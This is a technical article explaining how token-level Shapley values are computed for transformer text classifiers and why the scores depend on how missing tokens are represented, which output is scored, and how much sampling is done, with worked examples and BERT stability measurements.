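# Limits of token-level Shapley values for explaining transformer text classifiers

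## How a Shapley value is assigned to each token

Token-level Shapley values explain a text classifier's output by dividing the credit for it among the tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews gives one review a score of 0.9 for "positive". The method gives each token in the review a number, which is above zero if the token raised the score on average and below zero if it lowered it. The rule for dividing the credit comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they earn together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and most people now know it by that name.

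Part of the method's appeal is that it needs only a model's outputs. An analyst runs the model on altered copies of the text and compares the results. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that many commercial language systems show users only the outputs, even in health care, finance and law, where somebody may have to account for a decision.

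### How a transformer classifies a text

Much of the research on these scores has used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its close relatives. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises all the vectors together in a series of layers.

Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An algorithm called WordPiece selected the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's English vocabulary. Frequent words have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into subwords. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "scroll" and "ing". RoBERTa, a related model, instead uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often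 in the training text. It might merge "n" and "e" into "ne", then "ne" and "w" into "new". Both algorithms choose subwords based on frequency, so a subword may have no meaning on its own.

Each token enters the network as a vector, 768 numbers long in the original BERT, that encodes which token it is and where in the text it stands. Twelve layers follow. The main operation in each is attention, which computes for every token a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The layer first multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value (no relation to Shapley's values). It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and converts the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the value vectors under those weights. For the whole text at once:

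$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. BERT runs twelve such operations in parallel in every layer. Its attention also works in both directions, so the vector for a word depends on the words before and after it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). The vector for "good" in "not good" soon differs from the vector for "good" in "very good".

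To get from vectors to a class, the tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of every text. The final vector of that token, $h$, represents the text as a whole. A small classifier multiplies $h$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$ with one column per class. The result is one raw score per class, a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$y = \text{softmax}(hW)$$

For a choice among positive, negative and neutral, $W$ has 768 rows and three columns. Developers train $W$ on labelled examples and usually adjust the rest of the network slightly at the same time, which is called fine-tuning. This design is still current, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a way to get class probabilities from a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

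A linear classifier that counts words has one fixed weight for each word, so a word's contribution is its weight times the difference between its count and its average count. A transformer has no such weight, because by the last layer $h$ mixes information from all the tokens. To measure what "good" contributed, one has to remove it and see how the output changes, and that change depends on which other words are still there.

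### Players, coalitions and the formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same difficulty in economics. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives, for every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players), the amount $v(S)$ that the coalition can earn by itself. In an example from *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), some players own a left glove, others own a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. One left-glove owner and two right-glove owners can earn one dollar together. Shapley's rule credits each player with the change in earnings when that player arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. The left-glove owner completes a pair in four of the six orders, whenever they don't arrive first, and so gets two thirds of the dollar. Each right-glove owner completes a pair in one of the six orders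 and gets a sixth. Two words that supply the same evidence in a review split their credit much as the two right-glove owners do.

For a text classifier the players are the $n$ tokens of one text. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output, say the logit for "positive", when only the tokens in $S$ are present and some replacement fills the places of the others. When token $i$ joins a coalition, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the token's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value of the token is the average of its marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders:

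$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of tokens that join before $i$ in order $R$. This order determines only when each token joins and does not rearrange the sentence.

Many orders place the same tokens before $i$. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, set the formula above beside the more familiar one that results from grouping those orders together:

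$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens, and $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which the tokens in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. In a text of three tokens, it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other token, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other tokens. In a text of $n$ tokens, each coalition size has the same total weight, $1/n$. Half the weight in each score for a 20-token text therefore falls on fragments that lack at least ten of the other nineteen tokens, and few of these resemble text a person would write.

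Shapley proved that this average is the only rule with certain properties that one might ask of a fair division. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, list four of them, which for tokens come to this:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output for the full text minus the output when every token is missing.
- Symmetry: two tokens get the same score if they make the same change to every coalition that contains neither of them.
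- The null-player property: a token that never changes the output, whatever else is present, scores zero.
- Additivity: if a classifier adds up the logits of two models, a token's score for the sum is its score for one model plus its score for the other.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* credits Shapley's original paper of 1953 with three axioms, the first of which covers efficiency and null players together.

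Game theorists set the value of an empty coalition, $v(\varnothing)$, to zero, but a classifier returns some output even when every token is missing. SHAP therefore starts from a base value, the output expected when none of the input is known, and the token scores sum to the difference between the actual output and this base value. Mosca and colleagues give the example "Sorry! I wish that went better", with a base value of 0.5 and an output of 0.29, so the word scores must sum to -0.21.

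### The calculation for "not good"

A hypothetical sentiment classifier returns higher numbers for more positive texts. For the two-token text "not good", its output is 0 with both tokens missing, -0.2 with only "not", 0.8 with only "good" and -0.7 with both. The two tokens can be added in two orders.

| Order of joining | Change when "not" joins | Change when "good" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | -0.2 - 0 = -0.2 | -0.7 - (-0.2) = -0.5 |
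| "good", then "not" | -0.7 - 0.8 = -1.5 | 0.8 - 0 = 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | -0.85 | +0.15 |

The two scores sum to -0.7, which is $v(\text{both}) - v(\varnothing)$, as efficiency requires.

The +0.15 beside "good" is the average of two opposite effects. The word adds 0.8 on its own and subtracts 0.5 when "not" is present. A reader could easily misread the average as meaning that "good" made this phrase slightly more positive.

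A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes one token at a time from the full text and ignores all the other coalitions. It gives "not" a score of -1.5 and "good" a score of -0.5. Each score reflects a real change in the output when that word is deleted from the phrase, but the scores sum to -2.0, while the phrase's output is -0.7. Shapley values sum to -0.7 because they also average over texts other than the one the analyst asked about.

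### Estimating the scores of longer texts

An exact calculation for $n$ tokens needs a model output for every coalition, including the empty one. Each token can be either present or missing, so there are $2^n$ coalitions. That is 1,024 for ten tokens, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty, and BERT accepts up to 512 tokens. Yang and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to explain one text from 200 altered copies. At that rate, an exact calculation would take about five hours for a text of twenty tokens and about seven months for one of thirty. A general shortcut is unlikely because the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of tokens.

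Analysts therefore estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the two main approaches, sampling and regression, along with faster methods for particular kinds of models.

Permutation sampling follows the first formula directly. The program draws a random order, starts with every token missing, restores the tokens one by one in that order and runs the model after each step. One pass takes about $n$ model runs and yields one marginal contribution for every token. The program then repeats this with new orders and averages the results. For "not good", a single draw would give either -0.2 for "not" and -0.5 for "good", or -1.5 for "not" and 0.8 for "good", depending on the order drawn. Sampling only a few orders leaves the same kind of error in longer texts.

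KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a regression instead. It looks for the additive formula

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$$

that comes closest to the model's outputs across coalitions. The fit minimises the squared errors, and each coalition's error counts with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With ten tokens, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the weight of a coalition of five (about 0.0014). The empty coalition and the full text have infinite weight, so in practice the program fixes $\phi_0$ at $v(\varnothing)$ and forces the scores to sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

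The regression gives the right answer for the two-word phrase. If $a$ is the score of "not", the constraint makes the score of "good" equal to $-0.7 - a$. Only the coalitions "not" and "good" remain to be fitted, with equal weights, so the regression minimises $(-0.2 - a)^2 + (0.8 + 0.7 + a)^2$. The minimum is at $a = -0.85$, the same score as before. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always gives the Shapley values when it covers all the coalitions. When it covers only a sample of them, it approximates the values for all the tokens at once. In their tests, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy.

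### From 1953 to SHAP on text

Shapley published the formula in "A value for n-person games" in 1953, and Mosca and colleagues cite its use for scoring the inputs of statistical models from 2001 onward. One early version, Shapley regression values, retrained the model on every subset of the inputs, so a missing input was one the model had been trained without. Later versions made the method practical to compute by keeping a single trained model and replacing missing inputs with values from the training data. "Missing" then meant that an input's original value had been replaced, even though the model had been trained with that input.

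Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected this line of work to methods that had developed separately by showing that six existing methods all produce an additive formula like $g$ above. One of them, LIME, also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, but weights them by a rule of thumb. They then proved that only the Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores account for the full output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's score never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or raises its contribution to every coalition. The theorem applies to a given mapping from "present or missing" to real model inputs, so the scores are unique only once someone has decided how to represent a text with missing tokens.

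SHAP spread quickly. Mosca and colleagues counted about 3,200 papers from 2021 alone that cited it, and reviewed 41 methods that build on it or on Shapley values directly. KernelSHAP makes no assumptions about the model, so researchers could apply it to tokens unchanged. Methods made for text came soon after. HEDGE, from 2020, splits a text into phrases and then words, cutting where the interactions are weakest. PartitionSHAP, a later addition to the SHAP library, also arranges the tokens in nested groups. Mosca and colleagues consider scores for single words an oversimplification because a word's contribution depends so heavily on its context. Yang and colleagues still scored single tokens, but to reduce the computation they trained a second BERT model to predict the scores without any altered texts.

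### What the formula leaves open

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method of this family is free of assumptions, and that in Shapley-based methods the value function is often the choice that matters most. An analyst who wants to score the tokens of a text has to settle four things that the formula does not:

- The replacement for a missing token. Yang and colleagues put a padding token in its place, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Others use a mask token, a generated word or nothing at all, and the output for "good" alone may differ each time.
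- The output that $v$ reports. It can be a logit or a probability, for the winning class or for another. Sarpong and Commey's notation takes the logit. Scores that sum to the change in a logit do not in general sum to the change in the probability.
- The estimator, and with it the number of model runs to pay for.
- The players. Tokens are the usual choice, but words, phrases and sentences can receive Shapley values too. Naudot and colleagues warn that a new grouping creates a new game, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. With "not good" as a single player, the phrase scores -0.7 and "good" has no score of its own.

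## Representing missing tokens and choosing the output to score

A transformer classifier cannot read a text with a hole in it. To find $v(S)$ for "The food was not good" without "not", a program has to give the model some other complete input. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, cover many of the options with one formula:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\right]$$

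Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ the tokens that remain, and $x_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the other tokens. The replacements come from a distribution $q$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output over $q$. One model run gives this average if $q$ always supplies the same token, but each coalition $S$ needs several runs if $q$ draws random words from the training data or words that fit the remaining tokens.

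### Mask, padding and other fixed tokens

Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves the number of tokens and the positions of the others unchanged. BERT learned a vector for the mask during pre-training, when Google hid a small share of the tokens in each text and trained the network to predict them. The mask therefore represents a hidden word rather than the absence of one, and the network may use the context to predict that word, perhaps as "very" or "really". The score for "not" then measures the difference between "not" and an unspecified word in the same place.

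Yang and colleagues replaced missing tokens with padding tokens, as did Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) in *TextGenSHAP*, a method for models that generate text. This also keeps the other tokens in their original positions. In normal use, however, a padding token comes with an attention mask that stops other tokens from attending to it. If a program omits the mask, the model receives a vector it was not trained to interpret, and if the program includes it, the method becomes attention masking, which has different effects.

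BERT's vocabulary also has an unknown token for characters the tokenizer cannot otherwise represent, but many newer language models lack one. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words in medical exam questions with the string UNKWORDS before giving them to Llama-3.1-8B. A tokenizer treats such a string as ordinary text and may split it into several tokens, which shifts the position of every later token. The resulting scores measure each word's effect relative to a nonsense word.

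Another option is to set the token's input vector to zero and leave the text length and attention mask unchanged, as *XU-RS* (2026) does. No entry in the vocabulary has this vector. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses zero vectors partly because a vector can also be shrunk, for example to a quarter of its size, whereas a token can only be present or missing. If a classifier averages the final vectors of all the tokens instead of using the classification token, the method needs an extra step before the averaging, because the zeroed position still contributes a vector.

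*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values by replacing missing tokens with a mask token in one task and a space in another, so the two sets of scores measure slightly different things.

### Deletion and attention masking

Deleting "not" from "The food was not good" gives "The food was good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "food" gives "The was not good". In both cases, every later token moves one place to the left. If the program deletes characters and then retokenizes the text, the remaining characters can also form new tokens. For example, deleting the hyphen from "re-sign" gives "resign". A deletion score measures the effect of shortening the text, including any new meaning the shorter text has.

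In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) describe how deleting a token can change a number instead of removing it. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify people's incomes and diagnose heart disease from rows of data written as text, with fields such as "Age: 50". If the tokenizer splits 50 into two digits, removing the 5 leaves "Age: 0", so the output reflects a false age rather than a missing one. TabSHAP makes each field a single player and omits its name and value together. This works because a list is still valid with a field missing, unlike a sentence with its verb missing. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that instead of deleting tokens, many programs use a replacement that keeps the length or tokenization stable.

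Attention masking leaves every token in the input but prevents the other tokens from attending to the missing one. In each layer, the program sets the attention scores for that token's key to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The other weights grow so that they still sum to one. For example, if the first token is missing, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so masking the fourth token leaves a gap between the third and the fifth. The score measures how the output changes when the other tokens can no longer attend to the missing one. This method requires control over the model's attention, which customers of a commercial language model seldom have. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, AtMan, which alters the attention scores and records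 the effect on the output.

### Words from a language model

A language model can fill the gaps with words that suit the context, and the program can average the classifier's output over several such fillings. The main argument for this is that the classifier then receives texts like those it was trained on. Lin and colleagues added a second argument by proving that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs also get the same scores, provided that the replacements always produce realistic inputs. Fixed replacements give no such guarantee. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that behave differently on the artificial inputs SHAP creates, so that its scores don't reveal the models' use of sensitive information.

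Anchors, an explanation method that looks for words that are enough to fix a prediction, has an option to fill in missing words with BERT's guesses. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report that this option is ten times slower than masking, even on short documents, and doesn't give significantly better explanations. They also found that many of the generated sentences were still meaningless.

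Better language models could prevent the meaningless sentences, but they would also add more information of their own. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a text contains "York" and 0 otherwise, and the text is "New York". With masks, the Shapley value of "York" is 1 and that of "New" is 0. Suppose instead that a language model fills the gaps, and that it supplies "York" half the time when given only "New" and never when given nothing. The output is then 0 for the empty coalition, 0.5 on average for "New", and 1 whenever "York" is present. The Shapley value of "New" becomes $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$, and that of "York" becomes $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$.

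The classifier doesn't use "New", but the word gets a quarter of the credit because it helps the language model predict the other word. That credit is reasonable if the analyst wants to know which words carry evidence for the class, but misleading if the goal is to find which words the classifier uses. Generated replacements can also make the scores less stable, because a small change to the text can change the replacements. Lin and colleagues' upper bound on how much such a change can alter the scores is higher for context-dependent replacements than for fixed ones.

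Lopardo and colleagues' method, FRED, scores a token by the average fall in the output when the token is perturbed. It replaces the token with a random word of the same part of speech and, if the original word expresses a sentiment, the opposite sentiment. "Great service" might become "slow service". The score then measures the effect of reversing the word's sentiment, which may be much larger than the effect of removing the word. They also ran FRED with masks on the same texts. On restaurant reviews, removing the words that each version selected lowered a RoBERTa classifier's confidence by almost the same amount, 0.548 with masks and 0.542 with opposite words. However, the test replaced the removed words with an unknown token, which favours the version with masks.

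### Out-of-distribution inputs

Most of these inputs are out-of-distribution: the classifier's training data contained nothing like them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model that is trained to classify single words as positive or negative and explained by masking. Each explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask. The training examples included no lone masks, so the model could not learn from them what to return for one, and that output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues call explanations that violate such expectations "socially misaligned".

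They also compared five replacements on the same texts: attention masking, the mask token, deletion, zero vectors and generated words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and on SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since the missing tokens were the same under every replacement, any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

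Attention masking and the mask token were the best ways to represent missing tokens. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, it did so by up to 2.4 points for BERT and 4.7 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and generated words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

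Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, so the last result is weaker evidence against generated words than it looks. A language model given only a fifth of a favourable review can easily complete it as an unfavourable one. The classifier may then judge the new text correctly but be marked wrong against the original label. The experiment shows that generated words often change the answer, which can happen even when the text is ordinary.

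Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds texts with missing tokens to the training data. Each training batch contains every text twice, in full and with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, and both copies have the same label. They tested it with BERT on SNLI for every replacement except generated words, which would have required too much computation. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The largest difference they report was 2.2 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens missing. The training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

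This training also gives $v(S)$ a clearer meaning, because a model that learned the task perfectly would return the probability of each label given only the tokens in $S$. However, the scores describe the newly trained classifier, so this approach doesn't suit an analyst who needs to explain a classifier already in use.

### When a mask means "absent"

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same principle to pre-training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, trained to restore masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. They argue that for such a model, the mask is a learned representation of "no information at this position". Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Their training does not usually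 include masking, so they have no learned representation of a missing token, and zero vectors and padding are just as unlike their training input.

BERT's training only partly prepares it for missing tokens. Pre-training hid about 15% of the tokens and fine-tuning normally hides none, but Shapley values require outputs for texts in which most or all of the tokens are missing. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that the mask token was among the best replacements, but classifiers still became much more accurate after training on masked texts. Researchers still use mask tokens despite this argument. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50 open-source language models, describes a mask token as a common way to remove words.

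Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that leaves the model as it is. They measure what they call missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on full inputs and on inputs with random parts missing. Their method, MCal, then adjusts the logits $z$ of the damaged inputs:

$$z' = Wz + b$$

The correction fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the prediction for an input with missing parts matches the prediction for the full input. With four classes, it has only 20 parameters. It reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing input reduced the bias further. The published comparison of SHAP scores before and after the correction uses brain scans, so the benefit for token scores is less certain.

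A single correction also has a limited effect when $v$ is a logit. The $b$ term cancels out of every marginal contribution, and by additivity the corrected scores equal $W$ times the original ones, so the correction only mixes each token's scores for different classes. In a classifier with a single logit, it multiplies every token's score by the same number, which leaves the tokens' relative importance unchanged. Separate corrections, or scores based on probabilities, can change that relative importance.

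### Probabilities, log-odds and contrasts between classes

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses SHAP to find unsafe words in prompts, and scores them by the predicted probability of the class "unsafe". Qin and colleagues instead use the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. A 0.04 rise in probability adds 0.16 to the log-odds when it starts from 0.50, but 1.65 when it starts from 0.95.

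This can reverse the order of two tokens. Take a hypothetical review, "fun, moving, superb", with only its three words as players. The probability of "positive" is:

- 0.50 with no words, or with only "moving"
- 0.60 with "fun", whether or not "moving" is there too
- 0.95 with only "superb"
- 0.97 with "superb" and "fun"
- 0.99 with "superb" and "moving", whether or not "fun" is there too

| Token | Shapley value from probabilities | Shapley value from log-odds |
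|---|---|---|
| "fun" | 0.053 | 0.29 |
| "moving" | 0.013 | 0.65 |
| "superb" | 0.423 | 3.66 |

"Fun" matters four times as much as "moving" on the probability scale, but less than half as much on the log-odds scale. This is because "moving" has an effect only when "superb" is present, and the probability is then so close to 1 that it can hardly rise, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. Log-odds suit an analyst who wants to know how the evidence adds up, and probabilities suit one who cares about the confidence that users see.

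With three or more classes, the analyst also has to choose which ones to compare. Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into "billing", "refund" and "technical", and the word "invoice" always adds 2 to the logits of the first two and nothing to the third. The word's score for the "billing" logit is 2, but this does not explain why the classifier chose "billing" over "refund", because the word raises both logits equally. A contrast uses the difference between two logits as the value function. By additivity, the word's score is then the difference between its scores for the two logits, which is 0 for "billing" against "refund" and 2 for "billing" against "technical". Contrasts also give a score of 0 to a word that raises every logit by the same amount, whereas raw logits give it a positive score for each class even though no probability has changed.

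A language model that generates its answer has no fixed set of class outputs. TabSHAP takes the ten most likely next tokens and adds up the probabilities of those that stand for the same class, such as "Yes" and "yes". It then defines $v(S)$ as the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the class probabilities for $S$ and those for the full input. This captures changes in every class but loses their direction. If the full input gives a class a probability of 0.90, removing a field lowers the similarity whether the probability rises to 0.97 or falls to 0.80. TabSHAP also shifts the final scores to make the lowest zero, so no field can appear as evidence against the prediction.

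### How far the choices can move a score

The tokens' Shapley values sum to the classifier's output for the full text minus its output for the empty coalition, so the total can depend on how missing tokens are represented. Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 for a text of ten tokens. If it returns 0.50 when every token is masked, the scores sum to 0.45, an average of 0.045 per token. If it returns 0.80 when every token is deleted, the scores sum to 0.15, an average of 0.015, although the original text and the classifier are the same.

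If two replacements for missing tokens give different outputs only for the empty coalition, they rank the tokens in the same order. The empty coalition has a weight of $1/n$ in every token's score, so for a 10-token text, raising its output by 0.30 lowers each score by $0.30/10 = 0.03$. This can change a score's sign. A token that scores 0.02 with masks would score -0.01 with the other replacement and appear to count against the class.

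Replacements usually give different outputs for other coalitions too. Let $v$ and $v'$ be two value functions on the same scale that differ by at most $D$ on every coalition, and let $w_S$ be the weight of coalition $S$ in the Shapley formula. The scores of token $i$ then differ by

$$\phi_i - \phi'_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\Big(\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S \cup \{i\})\big] - \big[v(S) - v'(S)\big]\Big)$$

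Each square bracket lies between $-D$ and $D$, so the difference between two brackets is at most $2D$ in size. The weights sum to one, which gives

$$|\phi_i - \phi'_i| \le 2D$$

Lin and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for all $n$ scores together, showing that the distance between the two lists of scores is at most $2D\sqrt{n}$. They describe their guarantees as conservative. A score moves by close to $2D$ only if one replacement gives higher outputs than the other whenever the token is present and lower outputs whenever it is missing.

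A similar calculation covers rankings. Subtracting the Shapley formulas for tokens $i$ and $j$ and collecting terms gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\right]$$

These weights also sum to one, so the gap between two tokens' scores changes by at most $2D$. If $D$ is 0.05, two tokens whose scores differ by more than 0.10 keep their order under either replacement, but closer pairs may swap places.

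Finding $D$ exactly requires the outputs under both replacements for all $2^n$ coalitions. An analyst can instead compare the replacements on a sample of coalitions, but the largest difference in the sample may be smaller than $D$. A large difference suggests that the ranking may depend on the replacement, but a small one does not rule this out.

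## Why repeated runs give different scores

Once an analyst has chosen a replacement and an output, every token in a text has exactly one Shapley value. Sampling coalitions only estimates this value, and the estimate depends on the random seed. Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP twice on one Yelp review with the same BERT classifier, using 200 altered copies and a different seed each time. The two runs gave high scores to clearly different sets of words.

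### The error in permutation sampling

Permutation sampling restores the tokens in $m$ random orders and scores each token by the average change in the output when that token is restored. The scores have no systematic error, because all orders are equally likely, but they do have random error, because the change varies between orders. If a token's change has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across orders, its score has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

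A token's contribution varies between orders because tokens change each other's effects. In the "not good" example, "good" adds 0.8 in one order and subtracts 0.5 in the other, so its $\sigma$ is 0.65, more than four times its Shapley value of 0.15. If the classifier only added up fixed token weights, $\sigma$ would be zero and one order would be enough.

Suppose that two tokens have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and that the marginal contributions of each have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors when

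$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}{m}} = 0.02, \quad \text{so } m = 800$$

In a text of 20 tokens, each sampled order takes about 20 model evaluations, so 800 orders take about 16,000. With only 25 orders, the standard error of the gap is 0.057, almost three times the gap, and about 36% of runs would rank the two tokens incorrectly. Ranking two tokens equally reliably with a gap half as large would take four times as many orders.

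The errors in the two tokens' scores are rarely independent, because both scores are estimated from the same orders. If two words supply the same evidence, the one added first gets the credit, so a run that overestimates one word's score tends to underestimate the other's. With a correlation of -0.5 between their marginal contributions, the example would need 1,200 orders instead of 800.

### The error in KernelSHAP

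KernelSHAP instead fits its additive formula to a random sample of coalitions. For each coalition, the program draws a size $s$ from 1 to $n-1$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, and then picks $s$ tokens at random. This rule draws each coalition in proportion to its weight in the regression, so the fit counts every sampled coalition equally. For 20 tokens, about 30% of the draws contain either a single token or all but one, and only 3% contain exactly ten.

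In the regression, each classifier run helps to estimate every token's score, whereas a run in permutation sampling affects only the scores of the token that has just joined and the one that joins next. But when words interact, sums of token scores can't reproduce the classifier's outputs. The regression spreads this misfit over the scores differently for each sample of coalitions. With fewer than $n-1$ different coalitions, many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well, and the result depends on how the software selects one.

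### Measurements on BERT

Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much token scores for fine-tuned BERT classifiers vary between runs. They used 500 texts from Yelp, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, and 500 from MNLI, a sentence-pair task with the same three labels as SNLI. They explained each text with five random seeds and compared the runs in pairs. Their main measure of rank stability was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs put the tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many of the five highest-scoring tokens two runs had in common.

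| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top 5 | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
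| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200 samples, two runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens.

Permutation sampling with 25 orders appears far more stable than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but an order takes many more model runs than a sample. For a 200-token review, 25 orders take about 5,000 runs. Running time is a fairer comparison. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was as stable as permutation sampling with 25 orders and took 30% less time. On Yelp, permutation sampling took about 50% longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples. Its overall ranking was much more stable, but its top five tokens agreed slightly less between runs.

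The two measures can disagree because rank correlation covers every token, including the many words in a long review that hardly affect the output. Changes in the order of those words matter little to a reader. Overlap in the top five tokens is closer to what a reader sees, and it was also poor at the usual sampling budgets.

Stability was much lower for texts of 20 tokens than for shorter ones, and it generally kept falling as texts got longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and a sample is less likely to include any given one when the text has more of them. The gaps between scores may also shrink in longer texts, because more tokens share the same total. If doubling the length halves the gaps and leaves the standard deviations unchanged, permutation sampling needs four times as many orders to separate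 the scores as reliably. Each order is also twice as long, so the total number of model runs is eight times as high.

A small squared error between runs does not guarantee a stable ranking. For KernelSHAP with 25 samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, yet the rank correlation was only 0.04. The squared difference was 0.01 both with 8,000 samples and with 25 orders, but the correlations were 0.63 and 0.84. When scores are close to zero, the squared differences between runs are small even if the ranking changes. For example, if one run gives three tokens scores of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 and another gives them 0.013, 0.012 and 0.011, the ranking is reversed but the mean squared difference is about 0.000003.

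The squared difference on Yelp peaked at 0.82, with 200 samples. Reviews of around 200 tokens are a likely cause, because regressions are least stable when they have about as many observations as unknowns.

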